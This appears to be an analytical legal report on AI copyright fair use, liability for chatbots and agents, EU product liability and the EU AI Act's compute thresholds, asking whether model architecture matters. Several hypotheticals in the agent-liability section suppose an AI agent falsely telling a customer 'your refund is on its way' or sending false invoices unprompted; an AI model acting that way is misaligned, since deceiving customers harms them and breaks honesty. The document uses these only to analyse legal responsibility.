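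Other search tools have won. In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), the federal appeals court in New York held that Google could scan millions of books so that people could search them and view short snippets. The service gave readers information about the books without replacing them. The Third Circuit sided with the website UpCodes in April 2026, five months before it ruled against Ross. *US 3rd Circuit fair-use opinion could benefit AI companies* (Robertson, MLex, 2026) reports that the judges refused a preliminary injunction because they found UpCodes' use of copyrighted technical standards transformative. The amount of protected text shown to users can't alone explain these results, because UpCodes publishes such standards and won, while Ross never displayed a headnote and lost.

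So the system's competing purpose seems to have mattered more than the fact that it wasn't generative. The law firm Sterne Kessler also noticed scepticism at the June 2026 oral argument that a system with the same end function as the original could qualify as fair use.

Developers of general-purpose chatbots still have a serious argument. Ross's tool did one job, which Westlaw already did. A chatbot trained on millions of books can do things those books can't, such as translate a letter or repair a spreadsheet, and this may help its developer under the first fair use factor. But unlike Ross's tool, a chatbot can also write new books that compete with the ones it was trained on, which may hurt the developer under the fourth factor.

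The Third Circuit's ruling binds only the federal trial courts in its territory, and most of the large AI copyright suits are elsewhere. Getty Images sued Stability AI in Delaware, where the ruling would now bind the judge, but dropped that case in August 2025 and sued again in California.

### Two rulings on books

In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled within days of each other on language models trained on books. Both had access to the trial court's decision in *Ross*, but not to a decision on appeal.

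In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training the company's Claude models on books was highly transformative. He distinguished *Ross* because Ross had trained a competing tool for finding court opinions, while Anthropic had trained a model to write new text. Alsup did not need to separate the two differences, competition and new text, because both favoured Anthropic.

The ruling in *Bartz* has two limits that matter for other systems. The plaintiffs did not claim that Claude had given users copies of their books, and Alsup wrote that infringing outputs would have made it a different case. He also refused to excuse Anthropic for keeping millions of pirated books in a permanent library. That part of the ruling applies as readily to a diffusion model as to Claude, because how a company obtained its books has nothing to do with architecture. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion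 to settle the case before any appeals court had reviewed the decision on training.

Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta* two days later. Meta won, but he stressed that it won because the plaintiffs' arguments and evidence were weak, and that the ruling did not mean its training was lawful. He thought the fourth factor would defeat the developer in many cases because of what he called market dilution. A model trained on books can produce large numbers of new ones that take sales from the originals, even if they share no sentences with them.

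Chhabria expected this harm to vary with the kind of work. If a model can generate endless biographies, he suggested, readers will probably still buy Robert Caro's well-known biography of Lyndon Johnson, but less famous ones may lose sales. On this view, two authors whose books went into the same model could get different rulings. A finding about the market for one book is therefore weak evidence about the market for another, even when the model is identical.

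Alsup had rejected a similar argument by comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well produces competing authors. Chhabria thought the comparison inapt because teaching children to write doesn't enable one person to generate countless books in very little time. His answer is convincing, but plaintiffs still have to prove dilution, and the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* lost because they offered almost no evidence of it.

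There was also evidence that Meta's Llama models could not reproduce more than about 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' books. That fits the very low figures Cooper and colleagues found for *Sandman Slim*, by the lead plaintiff, Richard Kadrey. If J. K. Rowling sued over Llama 3.1 70B, Meta could cite *Kadrey* for its legal reasoning but not for its finding on reproduction.

### American cases on pictures and music

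None of the three best-known disputes about image and music generators had produced a fair use ruling by the end of 2025, but they show which facts the claimants consider important.

In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, a group of artists sued the makers of several image generators in January 2023. Judge William Orrick let their main copyright claims proceed in August 2024. The artists relied partly on a statement by Stability AI's then chief executive, who described Stable Diffusion as 100,000 gigabytes of images compressed into a two-gigabyte file that could recreate any of them. Measurements of extraction from Stable Diffusion don't support a claim that broad, but at that stage of a case a judge assumes that the claimant's plausible allegations are true. Orrick's decision allows the artists to try to prove that the model contains their works. It isn't a finding that diffusion models contain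 their training images, and another court should not cite it as one.

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, and Warner Bros. Discovery followed in September. The studios included in their complaints many Midjourney-generated pictures of famous characters, such as Darth Vader and the Minions. Midjourney pleaded fair use. Copyright in a character covers more than any single frame of film, so a picture of Darth Vader in a new pose can infringe without matching a training image. Extraction tests count only near-copies of particular pictures, so a low score would not help Midjourney much. The studios' evidence about outputs would look much the same if Midjourney switched to an autoregressive model that generated the same characters.

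The three major record companies sued the music generators Suno and Udio in June 2024. Suno answered that its training was fair use. Its defence differs from one involving books or pictures because American copyright in a sound recording does not cover a new recording that merely imitates the old one. A generated song can sound very much like a famous singer without infringing the record company's copyright, although it may infringe the songwriter's. The copies made during training therefore matter more to the record companies, as does any evidence that generated songs take listeners from recorded ones.

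Some of these claims ended in licences. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both Udio and Suno the next month, while Universal and Sony continued their claims against Suno. The settlements create no precedent, but they show that developers will pay for music to train on, which helps claimants if a court accepts lost licence fees as a form of market harm.

### The Munich court applies American law

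The Munich Regional Court also applied the US fair use defence in its July 2026 decision on GEMA's claim against Suno, and it distinguished the rulings in favour of Anthropic and Meta. EU rules require courts to decide a copyright claim under the law of the country for which the claimant seeks protection, so a German judge may have to apply a foreign statute.

The cases differ in ways that matter to the four factors. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* did not complain about Claude's outputs, and those in *Kadrey* had little evidence of copying in the outputs or of lost sales. The Munich chamber applied its theory of memorisation to Suno's model. Suno's product is also much closer to its training material. It makes songs, as GEMA's members do for a living, while people use Claude and Llama for many things besides writing books. In that respect Suno resembles Ross, although Suno's system is generative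 and Ross's was not.

None of these differences comes from Suno's mixture of transformer and diffusion components. The chamber's reading of American law doesn't bind U.S. courts, though a judge may treat it much like a thoughtful article on the subject. Its account of the evidence could be more useful to the record companies. But while a melody that reappears in an output helps prove GEMA's case, it doesn't show that Suno copied any particular recording into that output.

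### Which factors depend on architecture?

Under the first fair use factor, the purpose of a use depends on the product and its customers. Autoregressive and diffusion models are trained on different tasks, but the Third Circuit treated training as a step towards something else. A company would therefore have trouble arguing that a different training task gives the same product a new purpose. It would have a better argument based on the range of things its product does, but products built on either architecture can be narrow or general.

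The second factor concerns only the work that the developer copied, so a conclusion about one novel should apply to every developer that copied it. The trial judge in *Ross* decided this factor for Ross because headnotes involve little creativity. Novelists and photographers would expect to do better because their work is more creative. However, courts seldom give this factor much weight.

Architecture can matter under the third factor, at least indirectly. Developers of both kinds of model usually copy whole works for training, so the amount they copy is the same. But the trial judge in *Ross* considered how much of the headnotes reached the public, and found that none did. For a generative model, that amount depends on what the model has memorised and whether filters catch it. Luo and colleagues measured lower extraction rates for diffusion language models, which a company with such a model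 could cite as evidence. An autoregressive model with a good filter might release even less, as Anthropic's use of filters in *Bartz* suggests. In either case, the company would have to test its own product.

The fourth factor depends on what the outputs replace. Chhabria's dilution theory requires evidence about sales, such as whether readers who used to buy gardening magazines now ask a chatbot. Diffusion language models can write faster than autoregressive ones, which might make it cheaper to produce text in bulk, but their speed isn't evidence that anyone stopped buying the originals.

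The judges also disagree about a legal question within this factor. Bibas counted harm to a potential market for AI training data, which would let a publisher claim for the licence fee the developer never paid. Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count that loss. Chhabria thought the argument was circular, since the fee is owed only if the use was not fair. If an appeals court settles the question, its ruling should bind the courts below it for every kind of model, because a developer avoids the same fee whether it trains a search engine, a chatbot or an image generator.

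## Do liability rulings about chatbots apply to agents?

People also sue AI companies over harm, for instance when a chatbot gives a customer false information or a screening program rejects a job applicant. Most early rulings concern products like these. Companies now also sell agents, which can spend money or delete files without waiting for a person to act on their output.

Of the leading cases, only *Moffatt v. Air Canada* has ended in a final ruling based on evidence. The others have settled, are still undecided, or have produced only early rulings on whether a claim can go ahead or what should happen until trial.

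### Two meanings of "agent"

In law, an agent is a person or company that acts for someone else, the principal, with the principal's consent and under the principal's control. For example, when a lawyer signs a settlement for a client and has authority to do so, the settlement binds the client. Agents also owe duties to their principals, and other people can sometimes sue agents directly.

An AI agent is software, so it cannot consent to anything or owe a duty. But a company that runs software for a customer may be that customer's legal agent, whether or not the software is an AI agent.

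American contract law uses "agent" in yet another way. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, calls a program that acts without human review an "electronic agent". Two such programs can form a contract even if nobody looks at it, and the contract binds their users because the Act treats the programs as the users' tools. The drafters had simple ordering systems in mind, but the wording also covers language models.

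### A wrong answer and a wrong refund

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the airline's written policy did not allow claims after travel. In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay $650.88 in damages, the difference between the $1,630.36 Moffatt paid and the $979.48 that two bereavement fares would have cost with taxes and charges.

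To prove negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what a chatbot told people. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, answered that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website".

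His premise was that a company is responsible for the information it gives its customers. Air Canada told him nothing about how the chatbot worked, so he can't have relied on its architecture, and his reasoning would apply equally to a diffusion language model. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The decision has little authority, though. The law academic Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it "a low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially.

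Suppose the airline runs an agent on the same model, with permission to pay refunds, and the agent pays Moffatt $650.88 although the policy allows nothing. The airline is still responsible for its own system. But Moffatt has lost no money, and so has no claim for misrepresentation. The airline has lost money, and would have to ask for it back as a mistaken payment. Moffatt might have a defence if they had spent the refund in good faith on something they could not otherwise have afforded.

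If the agent sends a passenger's refund to a stranger's card, the airline still owes the passenger the money under its contract. The passenger doesn't have to prove negligence or reliance, which makes the case easier than Moffatt's. If the agent writes "your refund is on its way" when it has sent nothing, it has made a false statement like the chatbot's, and *Moffatt* applies directly.

A Singapore case on automated trading is harder to extend to AI agents. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), programs on a cryptocurrency exchange traded at about 250 times the market rate, and the exchange reversed the trades. It argued that the contracts were void because one side had known of the other's mistake. The Court of Appeal considered what the programmer had known, because the programs were deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input. An AI agent, whether it uses an autoregressive or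 a diffusion model, normally draws its tokens at random, and its programmer doesn't choose its individual actions. A court would therefore need another way to decide whose knowledge counts.

### When a chatbot counts as a product

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose app lets users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son Sewell died by suicide in February 2024. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of Garcia's claims proceed. Conway had to take Garcia's allegations as true in that ruling, and no jury tested them because the parties settled in January 2026.

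Florida imposes strict liability only on sellers of products. Strict liability doesn't require proof of carelessness. Character Technologies argued that its app was a service. Conway held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from its design, but not so far as they arose from the "ideas or expressions" in it. The complaints about design included the lack of an age check and characters that imitated human mannerisms such as stuttering. She drew on a Florida decision about the Lyft ride-hailing app, which had allegedly distracted a driver and caused a crash.

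None of those design choices depends on writing one token at a time. Conway's distinction should also be easier to satisfy for an agent. A company whose chatbot persuades someone to do something dangerous can argue that the harm came from ideas, but that argument is harder to make when an agent operating a heating system lets a house freeze, because the harm doesn't depend on persuading anyone. The company's free-speech defence would be weaker for the same reason. Conway was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that even the chatbot's words were speech, because the company had compared them to dialogue in video games without explaining how they were alike.

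Garcia also sued Google, where the app's founders had earlier built a language model called LaMDA. Conway wrote that Google would not have supplied a component of the app if Character Technologies had merely used similar technology, which Google had made public. The claim survived because Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed its own technology and the processors to run it. A shared architecture was therefore not enough to make one company liable for another's product.

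Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) treats *Garcia* as evidence that courts are extending to AI an approach they developed for social media. The law professor Eric Goldman is more cautious, and suggests in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that such early wins may give plaintiffs false hope. Judge Conway's ruling in *Garcia*, like any trial court's, does not bind other judges.

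### What a design-defect claim requires

To win a strict liability claim for design defect, a plaintiff generally has to prove that the defendant sold a product, that its design was defective when the product left the defendant's hands, and that the defect caused the injury. American states use two main tests of "defective". Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Under the risk-utility test, courts weigh the design's dangers against its benefits, often by comparing it with a safer design the maker could have used.

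Suppose an agent reorders patients' medicines and gets the dose wrong once in 100,000 orders, causing an average of $50,000 in harm per error. The expected harm is 50 cents per order. A pharmacist's check that costs 20 cents per order and catches nine errors in ten would prevent 45 cents of that harm. A design without the check would probably fail the risk-utility test, regardless of how the model generates text.

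A model with a different architecture could be the safer alternative. For example, a plaintiff might argue that a diffusion model would have made fewer dosing errors than the autoregressive one the company chose. The plaintiff would need tests of both models on the same task and proof that the alternative was practical when the company sold the product.

States differ on how much the plaintiff must prove. In *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015), Florida's Supreme Court refused to require proof of an alternative design. California allows either test, and once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

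California's rules matter for *Raine v. OpenAI*, which the parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The complaint alleges design defect and failure to warn, under both strict liability and negligence. OpenAI disputes causation and says ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). A copy of the Wikipedia article *Raine v. OpenAI* on Kris Yotam's wiki listed the case as ongoing in March 2026.

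Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count eight more suits by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs in mid-October 2026 alone. With so many allegations against one company, plaintiffs will want to tell a jury about incidents other than their own.

### Can incidents with one model be used against another?

American courts generally admit evidence of another accident only if it happened in substantially similar circumstances. Otherwise jurors may blame a company for its general reputation, and the trial may turn into a series of smaller trials about other people's injuries. In *Exum v. General Electric* (1987), a case about a commercial fryer, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., explained that the required degree of similarity depends on what the plaintiff wants to prove. The accidents must be closely similar to prove that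 a product is dangerous, but can be less similar to prove that the company knew of a danger.

Suppose a company sells a companion chatbot built on an autoregressive model, then replaces the model with a diffusion language model. A user of the new version is harmed, and the plaintiff offers evidence of five incidents with the old version. Whether those incidents are similar enough depends on the alleged defect.

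| Alleged defect | What the incidents must have in common | Use against the new version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The app doesn't check users' ages | The sign-up process | Strong, because the model plays no part |
| Safeguards weaken in long conversations | The weakening and its cause | Weak without tests of the new model |
| The model can't take back a harmful opening | Words that stay fixed once written | None if the new model can overwrite them |

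To test for the defect in long conversations, the plaintiff's expert could run the old conversations through both models many times. If the safeguards in both models fail at about the same point and at similar rates, the difference in architecture is a poor reason to exclude the incidents. If only the old model's safeguards fail, the incidents are weak evidence about the new one.

The five incidents may be admissible for another purpose even if the new model passes that test. They show that the company knew long conversations could go wrong, so it had reason to check the replacement. They would show the same about a rival company only if it had heard of them. Complaints in other lawsuits are weaker evidence still, because their allegations are unproven.

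The same method works when a chatbot is replaced by an agent. Suppose a chatbot misread "clear out my old drafts" and advised a user to delete a whole folder. If an agent built on the same model later deletes another user's folder, the chatbot incident helps prove that the model misreads such requests. The incident can't prove that the agent had too much permission, because the chatbot had no permission to delete anything.

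### Who acts when the software acts?

Two American cases about automated tools appear to conflict on this question. One attributes the software's work to the company that sells it, and the other to the person who uses it.

Derek Mobley applied for many jobs through employers that screen candidates with Workday's software. According to Chang (2026), every application failed, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday itself under three federal discrimination statutes, which also cover an employer's "agent". In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let him proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* explains that she found it plausible that employers had delegated the job of rejecting and advancing candidates to Workday. The alleged agent is the company, so the theory does not require its software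 to be an AI agent.

The premise is that the employer delegated judgment to the software, so Lin relied heavily on how much the software decided. The case for liability would be weaker for a program that only applied an employer's own rule, such as "reject anyone without a driving licence", and stronger for an AI agent that reads applications, interviews candidates and sends the rejections, whatever model it runs on.

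In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary permission for people over 40 to join the age claim. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) reports that she treated Workday's recommendation system as one "unified policy", although Workday said its effects varied between employers. Akin's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action for Discrimination Claim* notes that Workday can ask her to reconsider after the parties have exchanged evidence. Evidence that employers had used quite different models would help Workday.

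The law behind the age claim is also in dispute. HR Dive reports that Workday argued in January 2026 that the statute doesn't let job applicants sue over a policy that is neutral on its face but harms older people. The court issued an order on 6 March, and Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* sums up its overall effect as "not much, carry on". Nobody has yet decided whether the software discriminates. The case was still pending in late April, according to Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* (2026).

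*Amazon v. Perplexity* concerns an AI agent in the technical sense, an assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser that can shop for the user. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the assistant sends screenshots of the page in the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the assistant to carry out on the page. Only the browser, on the user's own computer, communicates with Amazon.

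Amazon told Perplexity to stop, then sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes a precedent in Amazon's favour, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). In that case the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a website can revoke a third party's access even if users have shared their passwords with that party. In March 2026 a trial judge ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon's password-protected pages.

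The Ninth Circuit lifted that order on 4 August. It held that the user, not Perplexity, "accesses" Amazon with the assistant's help. The judges wrote that however advanced the assistant is, "it is a tool, not a person". They added that courts should read unclear criminal statutes narrowly, and that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to prosecution. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court turned down Amazon's further request in September. The lawsuit continues, because the ruling concerned only a temporary order.

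The holding that only a person can "access" a computer under this statute should carry over to every AI model. The conclusion that Perplexity did not access Amazon's computers depends on the user's own computer being the one that contacts Amazon. Some companies instead run the agent's browser on their own servers, and for them *Power Ventures* looks like the closer precedent. Replacing Perplexity's model with a diffusion language model would change nothing, since the screenshots and instructions would travel the same way.

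The judges also limited the ruling to "access" under the hacking statute and its Californian equivalent. They did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other contexts, "including tort claims" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). Amazon can still set terms for its own customers.

The two cases are easier to reconcile because their facts and statutes differ. In *Mobley*, the employers allegedly handed a whole function to Workday, and the discrimination statutes mention employers' agents. The user in *Amazon* asked for each purchase, and liability under the hacking statute depends on who gained entry. A later court would therefore have trouble using either case as a general rule about who is legally responsible for what software does. In comments added to McCarthy's article, Goldman compares *Amazon*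 with the Cablevision case, in which the court found that the customer who pressed "record" made the copy. He warns that a provider that does more for its users could cross an "undefined and currently invisible line" and become legally responsible.

### The EU's new product liability rules

EU legislation has settled whether software is a product, a question Conway had to answer by analogy. Directive 2024/2853 says that it is, whether it comes on a device or as an online service. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while older ones stay under a 1985 directive. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity. None of these rules distinguishes between kinds of model.

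A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable uses and the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after sale. A maker remains liable for defects caused by its own later updates or by its failure to supply updates needed for safety.

Under the directive, claimants can recover for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data they don't use professionally. It could therefore cover an agent's deletion of a family's photographs. It doesn't cover purely financial loss or discrimination, so it would not have helped Moffatt and would not help a European claimant in Mobley's position. It doesn't cover either version of the refund example.

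The directive also excludes information as such. The EU's Court of Justice had already taken that view in *Krone-Verlag* (2021). A newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes, and a reader was injured. The Court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot's maker could argue that dangerous medical advice is also just information. The claimant would reply that the software is the product and that it malfunctioned. The maker can hardly make that argument about an agent that orders the wrong medicine, because the software itself placed the order.

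Claimants normally have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. The directive eases this in several ways:

- If the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
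- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court presumes it.

The company can rebut each presumption. The directive's preamble gives machine learning as an example of complexity and says a claimant doesn't have to explain an AI system's specific characteristics. A claimant could therefore win without knowing whether the model was autoregressive, although the company might use the model's architecture in its rebuttal.

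EU law also allows more reliance on evidence from other copies of a product. In *Boston Scientific* (2015), the Court of Justice held that a pacemaker could count as defective because it belonged to a series with a potential defect, even if nobody had shown a fault in that device. Copies of one model version are naturally comparable to a production series because their weights are identical. The comparison doesn't extend to a model with different weights, even one with the same architecture.

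### Does autonomous action call for new rules?

Some scholars think existing rules will fail as software becomes more independent. Mejia (2025) argues in *Persona Ex Machina* that the more autonomous machines are, the less their owners and users can be held responsible for what they do, so the law needs new measures. This argument is most convincing where liability depends on a state of mind. If an agent sends customers false invoices without anyone telling it to, no person intended to deceive them. A negligence claim may also fail if the developer and the user both took reasonable care.

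The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, backed Amazon's petition for a rehearing in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. It complained of "profound uncertainty" about when a company is responsible for its agent, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026).

The usual reply is that the law has long held people liable for harm they did not choose. Employers are liable for their employees' carelessness at work, even though employees make their own decisions. Sellers of defective products can be liable without being at fault. The Institute for Family Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* recommends treating AI as a tool and reaffirming ordinary product liability. Making the software itself liable would achieve little, because it owns nothing and a person or company would still have to pay.

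That reply seems right for the airline's refund agent, since the airline chose to let it deal with passengers and owes them what it promised in the contract. It is weaker when a stranger loses only money. Suppose a shopping agent, through nobody's carelessness, overloads a small shop's website, and the shop loses a day's sales. The shop has no contract with the developer or the user. Product liability in the EU doesn't cover the loss, American courts usually exclude it too, and negligence requires someone to have been careless. A legislature could cover such losses by making whoever operates the agent strictly liable, without deciding whether software can be a person.

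## Which AI regulations depend on how a model works?

A regulation applies to every system that meets its conditions, whereas a judgment decides a dispute about one system. A regulator's classification of one system should therefore carry over to any other system that meets the same condition. Lawmakers have used five kinds of condition, and changing a system's architecture does not affect them all in the same way.

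| What triggers the rule | Example | Could a change of architecture alone take a system out of it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use | EU duties for software that ranks job applicants | No |
| Capability | The EU category of general-purpose AI model | Only if the model can then do less |
| Training compute | The EU presumption of systemic risk | Sometimes, because designs need different amounts |
| Kind of output | The EU ban on systems that make intimate images of people without consent | No, if the output stays the same |
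| Technical design | A draft EU rule against models whose answers vary, for critical steps in making medicines | Yes |

Most of these examples come from the EU AI Act of 2024, which has separate rules for models and systems. A model is the trained network, while a system is a usable product, such as a chatbot, that normally contains a model and an interface.

### What counts as an AI system

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) starts from the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1) of the Act. Under that definition, an AI system runs on a machine with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. The system may adapt after its release, but it doesn't have to.

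In the Act's definition of an AI system, only the word "infers" concerns how the software works. The Act's preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people. A program that rejects every applicant without a driving licence is probably not an AI system, while a trained network that ranks applicants is one. Autoregressive and diffusion models both infer their outputs, so the definition applies equally to both.

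### Rules that depend on use

The Act's heaviest duties for systems apply to those it classifies as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside safety assessment under EU product law. It can also be high-risk because its intended purpose is listed in Annex III, which includes ranking job applicants, marking exams and judging whether someone should get a loan. The Act makes an exception for some listed systems that perform only narrow procedural tasks.

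A system's intended purpose is the one the provider gives in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, if a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as intended. A provider whose advertisements show the product screening job applicants can't avoid this with one sentence in the terms of service. The draft, which isn't binding, treats general chatbots the same way regardless of how they generate their output.

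The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The technical standards for high-risk systems were late, so the EU postponed the duties. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the Annex III list and 2 August 2028 for products.

The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of "safety component". An AI system now counts as one only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software that just makes a machine faster or more convenient doesn't qualify.

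The third change, in force since 2 December 2026, prohibits AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the rule by selling a system meant for this purpose, or by selling one without reasonable safeguards when such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result.

The ban applies to an image generator whether it uses diffusion or autoregression. But architecture may affect whether the generator's safeguards are adequate. The European Union lists refusal training, data cleaning and output filters as possible safeguards, and says they should be reasonable for the specific system. An output filter works on the finished picture, so evidence about it could apply to either design. Refusal training changes the model itself, so a provider would need to test that training on the model it sells.

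### General-purpose AI models

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. The definition mentions self-supervision, in which the training data supply their own answers, such as the next word or a hidden word. Self-supervision is an example and not a requirement, because the definition introduces it with the word "including". Even if it were required, autoregressive models and masked diffusion models would both meet the requirement, since both learn by self-supervision.

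Generality is hard to measure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore adds an indicative test with two parts:

- the developer used more than 10²³ floating-point operations to train the model
- the model can generate text, speech, images from text, or video from text

A floating-point operation is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers by a computer. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) compares the final threshold of 10²³ operations with the 10²² in an earlier working paper. The Commission raised the threshold because several models below 10²³ in its first set of examples were research projects from universities and non-profit groups.

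The indicative test can misclassify a model in either direction, and the definition then prevails. A model trained only to transcribe speech, using 10²⁴ operations, would pass both parts of the test because it generates text and exceeds the compute threshold, but it isn't a general-purpose model because it does only one job. A small model that fails the test can still be a general-purpose model if it is unusually general.

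The Commission also gives the example of a model that only fills in missing parts of pictures, which it excludes from the category because the model's range of tasks is narrow. That reason does not apply to a diffusion language model, which can translate, summarise and write code, though a company might cite the example because its model also works by filling gaps.

Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must document the models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

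### The presumption of systemic risk

A smaller group of general-purpose models has "systemic risk", which mainly means that their capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has such capabilities. Providers of models with systemic risk must test for dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

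A provider can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than expected from its training compute. The European Commission strongly advises such providers to include information about the model's architecture, test results and training. The architecture serves as evidence about capability, so a diffusion language model would not be exempt for being a diffusion model, but its provider could try to prove that the design yields less capability from the same amount of training.

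The Commission classifies the model before considering how well the provider controls it, so safeguards do not help the provider's argument at this stage. If the Commission accepts the argument, the provider must notify it again when any fact behind the decision changes substantially. A later change of architecture could require such a notification.

By July 2025, the models above the 10²⁵ threshold included GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months and reported that the Commission had not committed to updating it. The Commission could do so without a new act of Parliament. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model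 threshold* that France and Germany had already pushed for a higher threshold to spare their own companies.

### How to count training compute

For a dense transformer, in which every weight takes part in processing every token, the Commission accepts a simple approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token in training. The network uses about two, one multiplication and one addition, to make its prediction, and about four more to work backwards and find how each weight should change.

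A model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens gives:

6 × 70,000,000,000 × 15,000,000,000,000 = 6.3 × 10²⁴

That is far above 10²³ and somewhat below 10²⁵. The Commission allows an error of 30% in such estimates, and a figure 30% higher would still be only 8.2 × 10²⁴. The developer would have to train this model on almost 24 trillion tokens to reach the threshold for the presumption of systemic risk.

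Developers can instead count from their hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the time they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they actually achieved. This is easier for models that don't process text as tokens. The Commission applies it to an unnamed image diffusion model with one billion weights, which took 200,000 chip-hours:

200,000 × 3,600 seconds × 300 trillion operations per second × 50% ≈ 1.08 × 10²³

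The 50% figure is an assumption. At 45%, the result would be 9.7 × 10²², below the threshold. When a model is this close to the threshold, the estimate is little help in classifying it, and its provider should look at what the model can do.

### Why equal compute can mean unequal capability

The European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" for capability. It is a better proxy when the models being compared are similar. For example, a chess program and a chatbot could each take 10²⁴ operations to train, but only the chatbot could draft a letter.

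Models that do the same job can also differ in how much each training operation improves them. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token. If it has 400 billion weights but uses 40 billion per token, training it on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations. A dense model with the same number of weights would take ten times as many, about 3.6 × 10²⁵, which exceeds 10²⁵. The dense model would probably be better, but there is no reason to expect it to be ten times better by any useful measure.

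Diffusion language models also differ in how much of a training text they learn to predict. An autoregressive model learns to predict every token, while LLaDA, a diffusion model, predicts only the blanked-out tokens, which make up half the text on average. LLaDA still processes the whole text, so it makes about half as many predictions with a similar amount of computation, but it learns to use context on both sides of a blank.

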